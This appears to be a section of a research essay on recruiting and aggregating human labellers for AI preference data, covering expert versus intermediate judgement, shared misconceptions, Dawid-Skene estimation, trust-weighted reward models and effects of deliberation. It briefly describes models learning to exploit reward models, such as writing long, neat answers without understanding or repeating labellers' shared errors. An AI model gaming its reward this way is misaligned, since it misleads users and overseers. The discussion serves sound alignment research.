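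The professionals were probably right. A separate group of professionals marked individual errors, and their counts also favoured the human translations. From English to German, the machine translations lost more than four times as many points for mistranslation as the human ones. These markings are still expert opinion, but another translator can check whether a marked word is wrong. The professionals rated each passage three times and the crowd only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps across 1,418 passages.

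Crowdworkers were also lenient in an earlier project covering 11 languages, where they gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes this project and points out that a well-known claim of machines matching human translators relied on ratings by bilingual crowdworkers.

As in Jha's study, averages hid a lot of disagreement about individual items. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but their scores for individual passages had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. The groups used different methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

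Unlike the previous two studies, *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (Jones and Alcock, 2013) has a clear middle group, and its task is the closest to preference labelling. First-year mathematics students wrote a page about the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of an unusual function. Judges then saw two answers at a time and, without marking criteria, chose the one that showed better conceptual understanding.

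There were three groups of judges:

- The expert group consisted of mathematics lecturers and postgraduates.
- The peers were 193 students from the same first-year course.
- The novices were nine postgraduates in social science who had never studied calculus.

Jones and Alcock used a statistical model much like the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each group's choices into scores for 168 answers. When they split each of two groups in half, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.86 for the experts and 0.72 for the peers. The experts' scores correlated at 0.77 with the peers' scores and at 0.64 with the novices'.

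The novices did surprisingly well for people who could not follow the mathematics. They seem to have judged the answers by appearance. The file size of a scanned answer, a rough measure of how much the student had written, correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' and the novices' scores. In interviews, the novices justified their choices only by presentation. One praised an answer's diagrams but admitted to not really understanding the maths.

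This is dangerous for AI training. Length and neatness correlated with understanding among these students, but a chatbot can easily learn to write long, neat answers without understanding anything. The novices' labels would then become much less useful. Checking the labels for consistency would not reveal the problem, because the novices' choices fitted a single ranking at least as well as the experts' did.

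The peers' result is good news for projects that hire intermediates, and better conditions might have improved it. The peers had only a five-minute demonstration, some found the scans blurry, and one reportedly picked the worse answer every time in protest. More seriously, one student complained in the feedback that at least half the answers they had read wrongly described the function as continuous everywhere. Students who believed the function was continuous everywhere would probably mark down correct answers, and adding more such students would not help.

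The expert group also mixed lecturers with postgraduates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the top experts. For one outside check, Jones and Alcock compared each group's scores with marks from other tests on the course. The average correlation was 0.31 for the experts' scores and 0.20 for the peers' scores. This favours the experts, though the other tests may have measured different skills.

The labelling format may have mattered as much as who the labellers were. Jones and Wheadon report that peer assessment worked well when students compared two pieces of work, but that reliability and validity were poor when students judged each piece separately. A project that gets bad labels from intermediates should therefore check whether it could have asked them for comparisons instead of scores.

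### Labeller skill and trained reward models

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained separate reward models on top experts' and intermediates' labels for the same pairs. The closest studies vary a different factor.

*REALM* (2026) presents a method for training a language model while estimating how reliable each annotator is. In all fifteen tests, it correctly ranked annotators with preset levels of reliability without access to correct answers. Its estimates were less accurate for annotators of middling reliability, and those with a true level of 0.5 were estimated at anywhere from 0.33 to 0.82. On a dataset with only two possible answers, it estimated even an annotator with a true level of 0.9 at 0.28. This is a concern for preference labelling, where people usually choose between two answers. Real experts may be even harder to recognise, because someone who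 is right when everyone else is wrong can look unreliable.

Hiring more people can also make learning harder if they apply different standards. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes tests on simulated robot movements that increased the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of labelled pairs the same. One learning method got much worse as the pool grew, while another, designed to handle different standards separately, barely changed.

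*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering people by how carefully they seem to judge. Users compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and the method treats those who favour the stronger model more often as more attentive. This may catch people who click at random, but a specialist with good reasons to prefer the weaker model in their field could look careless.

To compare the two groups directly, developers could have top specialists and advanced students label the same few thousand pairs, then train otherwise identical reward models on the two sets of labels. They should test both models on pairs with known answers, because a test based on either group's labels would favour the model trained on that group. Repeating the training with different random starting points would show whether any difference was larger than chance. The same budget buys fewer labels from specialists,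 so a second version of the test should hold spending constant instead of the number of pairs.

Specialists can be expensive. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts $250 an hour to help build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of reward models that handle images and text. For questions with a known answer, the experts checked whether responses with the right final answer also used valid reasoning. The researchers removed 40% of these items because of flaws the experts found, which a labeller checking only final answers would have missed.

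### Easy and contested pairs

A project also has to choose which comparisons to include. When labellers split evenly, the two responses may be about equally good, or one may be better in a way that most of the labellers can't see. Dropping all these pairs makes the data cleaner but removes many of the difficult cases.

In the clearest experiment on this, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of text summaries. One model learned from the pairs labellers agreed on most, one from those they agreed on least, one from a balanced range of agreement, and one from a random set. For example, labellers had split 11 to 11 over two summaries about a road trip, but voted 22 to 0 on a pair about someone dating a married man.

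The balanced set gave the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. The choice of pairs also affected what the models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared their scores with experts' ratings of other summaries:

| Training pairs | Rank correlation with factual consistency | Rank correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 |
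| Balanced range | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The balanced set produced the most accurate model overall, but that model's scores were much less closely related to factual accuracy than those from the high-agreement set. That could be a bad trade for medical advice. This single study covered one task and did not vary the labellers' skill.

Other results are more favourable to dropping difficult pairs. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small AI model labelled comparisons, and a larger model trained only on those where the small model was most confident. With one pair of models, training on the most confident 30% gave a score of 70.0, compared with 66.7 for all of the small model's labels and 65.7 for human labels. The scores are based on a "gold" reward, which may have its own biases. However,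 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions earlier work in which leaving out low-confidence samples generally did not help reward models.

These results don't agree well enough to support a fixed ratio of experts to non-experts. A sensible starting point is to include labellers with a range of expertise, measure factual accuracy separately, and record agreement within each group. If students disagree about a pair of responses but specialists agree, the pair may be difficult rather than a matter of taste.

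### Mistakes and differences in taste

When two groups disagree, one of them may be mistaken, or they may want different things. The crowdworkers who missed mistranslations were probably mistaken. Creative writing is a good example of groups wanting different things, though even there such differences are hard to separate from mistakes.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers and AI models produce short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The judges were 28 people from leading American creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which.

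When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained writers preferred the human passages and the general readers preferred the AI passages. The published odds ratios imply that trained writers chose the AI passage for its quality about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57%. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages, with trained writers choosing them 58% of the time and general readers 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a related experiment in which expert judges showed the same reversal, while lay judges preferred the AI throughout.

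The trained writers seem to have noticed features that mattered less to the general readers. They penalised passages that software could easily identify as AI-written, and clichés explained a small part of this effect. Someone who has read hundreds of manuscripts will recognise a cliché that seems fresh to somebody else, but whether it spoils the story depends partly on what the reader wants. The trained writers may also have been biased, because they had written the human passages, although they never judged their own.

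Trained writers also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. For the quality of the first set of passages, *kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. General readers may have more varied tastes, or some may have judged carelessly, but kappa can't distinguish between these explanations.

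In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for patterns in the tastes of 101 readers of AI and human stories. They measured 17 features of each text and trained a small model to predict each reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, favoured themes, rhetorical variety and emotional development.

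That fits the idea that the groups want different things, but some of the apparent difference between readers may come from differences in the texts or rating forms. Marco and colleagues combined five datasets, each with ratings mainly from one type of reader. For instance, business students rated film synopses, while critics and writers rated short stories, some from *The New Yorker*.

The choice of readers matters when developers build reward models for writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a standard derived from Reddit users' votes on stories, while *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) checks a reward model against rankings by nine professional writers. The same model could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

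Differences in taste also cause disagreement outside fiction. *Diverging Preferences* sorts the reasons labellers disagreed in the MultiPref dataset, allowing several reasons per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements examined by hand, format in 20%, and factual or other errors in only 14%. Ordinary reward models scored one answer clearly higher even when people had disagreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label did not solve this.

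Experts also disagree with each other about what matters. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians each made recommendations in 50 cases involving conflicting values. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.244, and in 24 of the cases neither option received more than 70% of the votes. More medical training would not necessarily have settled these cases.

Non-experts sometimes know something that experts don't. Although physicians can tell whether medical advice is correct, patients are better judges of whether they understand it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's medical answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. The study had only five physicians and ten laypeople, but the problem is familiar.

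A project can often find out why its groups disagree. It should first use hidden repeats to check that they aren't just inconsistent. After that, there are several things to try:

- **Ask separate questions.** "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which would you rather receive?" may get different replies. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about style and quality separately, and general readers showed no clear preference on style while favouring AI on quality.
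- **Plant known errors.** If one group keeps choosing answers with a wrong drug dose or a mistranslated sentence, it is missing errors.
- **Remove the errors.** The project can fix the mistakes in both answers and make them about the same length. Any consistent disagreement that remains is more likely to be about taste.
- **Show people the missing fact.** A student who preferred the seizure answer without a scan might change their mind after learning what a scan can reveal. Someone who accepts the fact but still makes the same choice probably has different priorities.

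In the last test, people may change their answer just to please an expert. It is safer to present the fact without saying who supplied it or which answer it favours, and to include some pairs where the added fact should make no difference.

Removing errors can also make the task much harder for a reward model. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on writing preferences without differences in grammar, factual accuracy or length. Standard reward models, which reach 95% accuracy on a benchmark with more objective tasks, got 52.7% right. Models that wrote out their reasoning first got 81.8%. So a standard reward model may fail to learn from even excellent judgements of style.

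How a project should handle disagreements between experts and non-experts depends on the purpose of the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about what is true or good, or have the authority to decide what the system should do. In the first role, a label that departs from the designers' intentions is a mistake. In the second, the project should trust whichever group is more accurate. In the third, a group's preferences count even if experts dislike them. For example, a project that writes leaflets for patients might let physicians overrule patients about a dose but not about which explanation is clearer.

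## Working out how many intermediates equal one expert

Specialists are expensive, so a project manager may wonder whether several students could do the work of one specialist. The answer depends mostly on whether the students make the same mistakes, and the calculation is easiest if they don't.

Suppose a specialist picks the better of two answers 85% of the time and each student does so 70% of the time. (Both figures are illustrative.) The project asks an odd number of students, *n*, and goes with the majority. If each student is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

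$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The term in tall brackets is the number of ways to choose *k* students out of *n*, and the sum covers every case in which more than half of them are right. With three students, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³). Exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong and each case has a probability of 14.7%. Adding these, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five students reach 83.7% and seven reach 87.4%, so it takes seven to beat the specialist.

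It takes seven students because the project needs a verdict on every pair. When two students agree, they are right 84% of the time, since both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on only 9%. But they agree on just 58% of pairs, which leaves 42% without a verdict.

If the specialist and some students have all labelled the same pair, counting their votes equally wastes information. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the best rule for independent votes, which is to weight each person's vote by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is their probability of being correct. The specialist's vote then has a weight of 1.73 and each student's has a weight of 0.85, so the specialist narrowly outweighs two students who disagree, but not three.

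### When students share a mistake

Now suppose that 15% of the pairs involve a common misconception. Perhaps a popular textbook recommends a lumbar puncture after every first seizure, which would explain the mistake in the student's rationale about the 50-year-old patient. On these pairs each student is right only 20% of the time. Each must then be right about 79% of the time on the other pairs to keep the average at 70%.

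| Number of students | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, with the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 80.1% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 82.1% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 84.9% |

The last column never passes 85%, however many students the project hires, because adding students removes independent mistakes but makes shared ones almost certain. The majority vote of a large group gets nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misconception pairs wrong. On the misconception pairs, one student is right 20% of the time, a majority of five 6% of the time, and a majority of twenty-one about 0.1% of the time.

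The ceiling is roughly the share of pairs on which a typical student is more likely to be right than wrong. If the misconception affected only 5% of pairs, the ceiling would be 95%, and a big enough group of students could still beat the specialist. Finding out how common the affected pairs are is therefore more useful than counting labellers.

Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. When five students are unanimous, they are right 98.6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 84% of the time with the misconception.

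A reward model trained on these labels will learn the misconception. On ordinary pairs, 79% of the labels favour the better answer, which under the Bradley-Terry formula implies a score gap of 1.31 in the right direction. On the misconception pairs, 80% favour the worse answer, which implies a slightly larger gap of 1.39 in the wrong direction. When developers then train the main model to earn high scores, it will start recommending unnecessary lumbar punctures because the reward model scores those answers higher.

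A pilot can catch some of this. In the trial sketched earlier, five students each judged 40 pairs with known answers. If each student were wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, all five would get the same pair wrong about once in 400 pairs. With the misconception, all five would get about one pair in 20 wrong, or two of the 40 in the trial. A manager who finds even one such pair should ask the students why they chose as they did.

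### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

There are often too few known answers to measure each labeller's accuracy directly. Hospitals face the same problem when several clinicians describe a patient and nobody knows for certain who is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the true answer is unavailable.

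The procedure can start by treating the majority verdicts as provisional answers and counting how often each person disagrees with them. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to people who seem accurate, and uses the new probabilities to update each person's error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene called it a slow but sure way to find the error rates that best fit the data. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model to anaesthetists rating patients' health, to combine their ratings and identify the kinds of errors each one makes.

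It may seem strange that anyone could measure accuracy without knowing the answers, but with three people and two options, a little algebra shows why it works. Let *d* be twice a person's accuracy minus one, so that a guesser scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. If mistakes are independent, and *a* is the share of pairs on which two people agree, then 2*a* − 1 equals the product of their *d* values. Three people give three such equations, and solving them for the first person gives

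$$d_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

Take the specialist and two students, with independent mistakes. The specialist agrees with each student on 64% of pairs, and the students agree with each other on 58%. The formula gives 0.28 × 0.28 / 0.16 = 0.49, so the specialist's *d* is 0.7 and the accuracy is 85%, as it should be. The same calculation gives 70% for each student. (As with any agreement figure, this assumes that people are usually better than chance.)

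The misconception makes the formula's estimates wrong. If the specialist doesn't share it, the specialist still agrees with each student on 64% of pairs, but the students now agree with each other on 67%. The formula then estimates that the students are 79% accurate and the specialist 74%, so the project would trust the students more than the specialist because the students share a mistake. More labels from the same three people would not help, since a specialist who is 74% accurate and two students who are 79% accurate and make independent errors would produce the same pattern of agreement.

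Balasubramanian and colleagues built a more extreme example with three annotators, two of whom tended to vote together. For one combination of votes, a calculation that assumed independence gave one label a 97% probability, although its true probability was only 4%. The calculation used each annotator's correct error rates, so the error came entirely from ignoring how the annotators' votes were related. But that combination occurs in only about one case in 400.

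Their tests on real data are more useful. They combined the verdicts of six AI models on whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. A method that modelled how the judges' votes moved together was right 90%, 79% and 68% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The gains are substantial, but the "correct" answer for toxicity was itself a majority vote by people, so that test couldn't detect mistakes most people share.

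The method also has less information to use in preference labelling. Part of its advantage came from learning that judges agree in different ways on toxic and harmless comments. "A" and "B" are only positions on a screen, so a mistaken consensus for A looks just like a correct one. The same caution applies to the simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), where the Dawid-Skene method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels from three labellers, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. In that test, the labellers missed true matches more often than they raised false ones, and the method could estimate the two error rates separately.

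Real differences of opinion are also a problem for the Dawid-Skene method, which assumes that each item has one true answer. That may be reasonable for a drug dose but not for the tone of a patient leaflet. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the method on ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe and found that it treated legitimate minority views as incompetence.

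### Reward models that learn whom to trust

Newer methods estimate reliability while training the reward model. The simplest way is to add a trust value for each labeller to the Bradley-Terry formula, as Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do:

$$P(\text{labeller } k \text{ prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_k (r_A - r_B))}$$

A trust value of 1 gives the ordinary formula. A value of 0 removes the labels' influence, and a negative value reverses the labels, so someone who consistently picks the worse answer still provides useful information. Labellers don't have to judge the same pairs, because the shared reward model connects their judgments.

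Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated labellers. Training found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one hostile labeller, who tended to prefer the worse option. With one reliable labeller and three hostile ones, it failed in all 200 runs and learned to reward bad behaviour. In mixtures of ten, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered hostile ones, and was near chance when the numbers were equal. When training began from large random scores instead of zero, the success rate with three reliable labellers and one hostile one fell from 100% to 36%.

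The students' misconception is hard to catch because they aren't hostile. They are right 70% of the time overall, so a single trust value for each student will be positive, and the reward model will learn their lumbar puncture mistake. A project could let trust vary by topic, but within the affected topic the students have the same effect as a hostile majority. Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work by Czempin and colleagues that lets expertise vary with the situation, and it relies on a trusted set of labels to choose the final version of the model.

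*Users as Annotators*, which proposes judging users' attentiveness by how often they favour the stronger of two models, has a similar limit. Suppose a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive and the stronger model better on only 60% of questions, or the stronger model may always be better and the user mostly clicking at random. We can't tell which is true from the clicks alone. The paper proposes having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to find out how often the stronger model is better. Here, a small number of reliable labels seems to help more than a better method of combining unreliable ones.

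### What inconsistency reveals

There is a respectable argument that some inconsistency helps. When seven out of ten people chose A in the earlier seizure example, the score gap was 0.85. If people choose A 95% of the time, the same formula gives a gap of 2.94. A judge who never errs picks A every time in both cases, so their choices show that A is better but not by how much.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, worked this out for labellers with different levels of consistency. Their formula multiplies the score gap by the labeller's consistency level. Someone at level 1 would choose A 70% of the time for the smaller gap above and 95% for the larger one. At level 4, those rates would be 97% and more than 99.99%. If the level-4 person judged the closer pair twenty times, there would be about an even chance of seeing no mistakes, in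 which case the two pairs would look the same.

They tested the idea on a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 labellers at levels from 0 to 4. An algorithm that picked the most informative labeller for each question learned faster than one that always asked the most consistent labeller. It chose consistent people early on, to learn which features were good or bad, and less consistent people later, to learn how much each one mattered. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to labellers who also differ in cost.

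Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, applied a broader version of the argument to learning people's goals from their behaviour. When merging into traffic, a driver who plans well ahead behaves the same way whether or not they care much about speed, so watching them reveals little about their preferences. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road, while one who cares less simply merges. In their simulation, which had four possible sets of preferences, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the uncertainty over which set was correct, but watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none.

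Chan and colleagues also tried eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism and short-sightedness, in small artificial decision problems. At the right strength, seven of the eight made the agent's goal easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. The researchers proved that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about the goal while irrational behaviour reveals it completely.

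All of this requires a correct model of how people err. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased behaviour as merely noisy, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without its exact strength. Barnett and colleagues assume that the algorithm is given each person's consistency in advance. Without that information, 70% agreement could mean that careful people judged a small gap between the options or that careless people judged a large one.

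The argument also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the difference between the answers grows. This fits someone who is tired or rushed, but a student with a misconception will keep choosing the wrong answer even when the difference is very large. A project can also learn the size of the difference without relying on mistakes, by asking a specialist how much better A is or by comparing answers with different flaws, such as one that leaves out a scan and one with a confusing layout. So the argument seems a good reason to keep individual votes instead of only the majority verdict, but a poor reason to hire less consistent people.

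### Chess models that outplay their teachers

If the crowd's mistakes differ, a model trained on mediocre work can become better than anyone who produced it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this by training small language models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models trained on the two weaker groups played at about 1500, well above the best players in their data.

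The improvement depended on how the models chose their moves. A language model gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how closely its choices follow those probabilities. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position and the rest split evenly between three blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model imitates the whole group and finds the right move 40% of the time. Near zero, it nearly always plays the most common move, which in this case is the right one. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model that reproduces the group's probabilities exactly can't beat the best member of the group.

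Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where weak players tend to blunder in different ways.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the players' games lacked variety, and they found that the moves were less varied than in the weaker groups' games. They could measure this only in positions that came up often, which left out most of the middle of the game. Another possible explanation is that a small model that isn't given the board position reaches its limit at around 1500, whatever games it is trained on.

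In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of made-up facts and were randomly wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

The simulated experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the correct one came up most often even when most answers were wrong. That could not happen with preference labels, because a labeller choosing between A and B has only one way to be wrong. If each labeller is right 20% of the time, the majority is nearly always wrong. Chess is closer to the made-up facts, because most positions offer many bad moves.

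Developers also use feedback differently from recorded game moves. A model that imitates moves stays close to what people have played, but training against a reward model favours whatever answers score highest, including answers unlike any the labellers saw. If the labellers shared a mistake, the model will learn to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues could check their chess model by playing 100 games against each of three levels of a standard chess program, but a project that hires people to judge ethics or alignment research has no equivalent opponent to test against.

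Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions and describe another way for a model to outperform its sources. If people write mostly about what they know, more of the model's training text on law comes from lawyers, and more of its text on cryptography comes from cryptographers. Preference projects usually lose this advantage by assigning pairs to whoever is available. They could recover some of it by matching pairs to labellers' training or letting labellers skip pairs, although a student with a misconception may see no reason to skip.

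## Deciding how long labellers should think

The calculations above gave each labeller a fixed accuracy, but accuracy probably depends on how long labellers look at a pair of answers and what else they are asked to do. The senior physician judged the seizure answers in fifteen seconds, while the student took ten minutes and wrote down reasons. Another two minutes might have improved the physician's label, and writing down reasons might have made the student's better or worse. A project manager influences the time and the tasks by setting time limits and pay per item, and by deciding whether to ask for reasons.

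### Do experts need to deliberate?

The Dreyfus brothers held that experts in familiar situations respond without deliberating. In 2018 Fernand Gobet, who studies expertise, objected that this conflicts with the evidence. Adriaan de Groot's 1940s research on chess players, and later studies building on it, showed that experts search through possible moves when they need to. Gobet also thought the theory conflicted with common sense, and that historians of science would one day have to explain its influence.

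In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) call this a caricature. The Dreyfus brothers' 1986 book has a section on "deliberative rationality", which covers experts who are unsure what to do in a familiar kind of situation. A chess master who senses an opportunity, for example, works through a sequence of moves and then judges the resulting position by intuition. Dreyfus and Rousse still give calculation a minor role. They say it is practical in chess because players can see a future position as clearly as the present one, which isn't true of most work. They also repeat Dreyfus's point that masters play well even at ten seconds a move.

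The reply rebuts Gobet's claim that the theory leaves no room for search, but the ten-second games are less convincing. They show that a hurried master is still much better than most people, but people running a feedback project also need to know how much better the same master would be with five minutes. *Expert intuition* takes a middle position, that experts build their intuitions through long deliberate practice and refine them by deliberation when a situation isn't routine. If both sides accept that experts sometimes deliberate, the useful question is how much they gain from it.

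### Gains from thinking

Moxley and colleagues (2012) tested whether thinking improves players' moves on chess problems with a clear best move. They used a chess program to score the first move each player considered and the move the player chose after thinking. Experts and less skilled players both chose significantly better moves after thinking, on easy and hard problems alike. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) presented the result as a sign that people are better off thinking.

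This counts against the idea that experts simply recognise the answer, since thinking should then have added little on the easy problems. But both groups improved, so it doesn't show that a slow intermediate can replace a fast expert. Calculation also helps more in tactical chess than in most work, because a player can follow a line of moves to its end. A physician comparing two answers can't work out what will happen to the patient in the same way.

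*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) separated tactical positions, where the consequences come soon, from strategic ones, where they come much later. Players at three levels of skill made a quick choice, named other candidate moves, and then gave their best choice. The weaker players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. A wrong dose, which one careful look can catch, may be the closest thing in a medical answer to a tactical blunder. If so, rushing the students would do the most damage on answers with a single serious fault.

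Other tasks favour intuition more. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) describes two laboratory studies of tasks that don't break down into parts, one involving basketball and the other authenticating designer handbags. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people with high expertise than among those with low expertise. This result is only relative, so experts may still benefit from analysis. It suggests giving labellers time to check a dose or a citation, and perhaps asking for their first impression of tone.

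First impressions can also closely match later opinions. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes a study in which people watched ten-second clips of 13 college teachers and rated them on traits such as enthusiasm and confidence. These ratings correlated above 0.70 with the assessments of students who had spent a semester with those teachers. Ratings based on two-second clips matched just as well. However, the students may have been responding to the same warmth and confidence, so the match doesn't show that either group could recognise good teaching. Similarly, a labeller's quick judgement of an AI answer may predict how much users will like it, but not whether it is correct.

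### When giving reasons changes the judgement

Extra time may also do harm if people spend it explaining themselves. The best-known evidence is *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), in which 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had found to vary widely in quality. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who had explained their tastes correlated at 0.11 with the trained tasters' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other group.

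In a second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler suggest a different explanation for each kind of thinking. People who look for reasons may focus on poor criteria and base their choice on them. People who evaluate many attributes may give more moderate judgements, so the options seem more alike. A labeller who has to justify a choice could easily settle on length or layout because they are easy to describe, even if something else caused the original preference.

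There are good reasons to be careful with the jam result. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their preferences, so they had to rely on memory. The MIT Press Reader mentions an early version in which people explained each jam immediately after tasting it, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but only five people took part, so it isn't conclusive. Students also have no obvious reason to like the jams that trained tasters like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people's attitudes might be better informed after they think about reasons, but argue that the change in attitude can have negative consequences.

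A project has no good reason to interrupt its labellers in the hope that they will judge better unconsciously. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues showed people 40 facts about four imaginary cars in random order. Of those who were then distracted with anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought about the choice. But the people who thought about it could not look at the facts again, which is very unlike labelling. Many researchers failed to reproduce the effect, and in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not.

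### Judgement that outruns vocabulary

The jam study did not compare people with different levels of skill, but Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, did. They expected descriptions to cause trouble for people who could taste much more than they could put into words. Their study had three groups:

- The 39 novices drank red wine less than once a month.
- The 43 intermediates drank it about seven times a month but had little or no formal training.
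- The 25 experts were wine professionals or had taken several wine seminars.

Participants spent up to a minute tasting a red wine from an opaque cup. For the next four minutes, some wrote a description precise enough for another person to identify the wine, and the others did a crossword. Then they all tasted four wines and rated how sure they were that each was the one they had tasted first.

Writing a description made the intermediates significantly worse at recognising the wine. It had almost no effect on the experts, and the novices seemed to do slightly better, although that could have been chance. In the crossword condition, the intermediates recognised the wine about as well as the experts, but their vocabulary was much weaker. On a short quiz about wine terms and facts, the novices averaged 1.1 points, the intermediates 1.9 and the experts 3.8.

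Writing a description seems to have changed what people relied on. Among those who did the crossword, people who drank red wine more often were better at recognising the wine, with a correlation of 0.40. Among those who wrote descriptions, drinking frequency didn't predict success, but quiz scores did, about as well as drinking frequency had in the crossword group.

Melcher and Schooler's intermediates have more in common with a physician who has treated thousands of people but never taught than with a medical student. The student is almost their reverse, having learned the vocabulary before seeing many patients. If the explanation is right, asking for reasons could most impair the judgment of some of a project's best judges, while articulate students would be fairly safe. So a short test of how well candidates explain cases could be more useful than knowing their seniority.

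This is still one small study, and its 25 experts, split between two conditions, are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The harm also disappeared when everyone repeated the task with a second set of wines, because the intermediates who wrote descriptions improved sharply. They may have learned to switch between taste and words. But groups that do badly by chance also tend to do better the next time, so part of the first result may have been a fluke. The participants also had to remember a taste, whereas labellers can reread both answers.

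The wine study built on a 1990 finding, since replicated, that describing a face can make it harder to recognise. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, had people watch a video of a robbery and later try to pick the robber out of a line-up. People who described the robber immediately after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to choose correctly than people who had done an unrelated task. When people wrote the description 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, the difference was 16 points. If labelling works in a similar way, the worst time to write reasons would be immediately before choosing.

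### Recording the label first

The usual remedy is to make people submit their label before they explain it. This stops the written reasons from changing that label, but being asked to explain can still affect their judgement in other ways.

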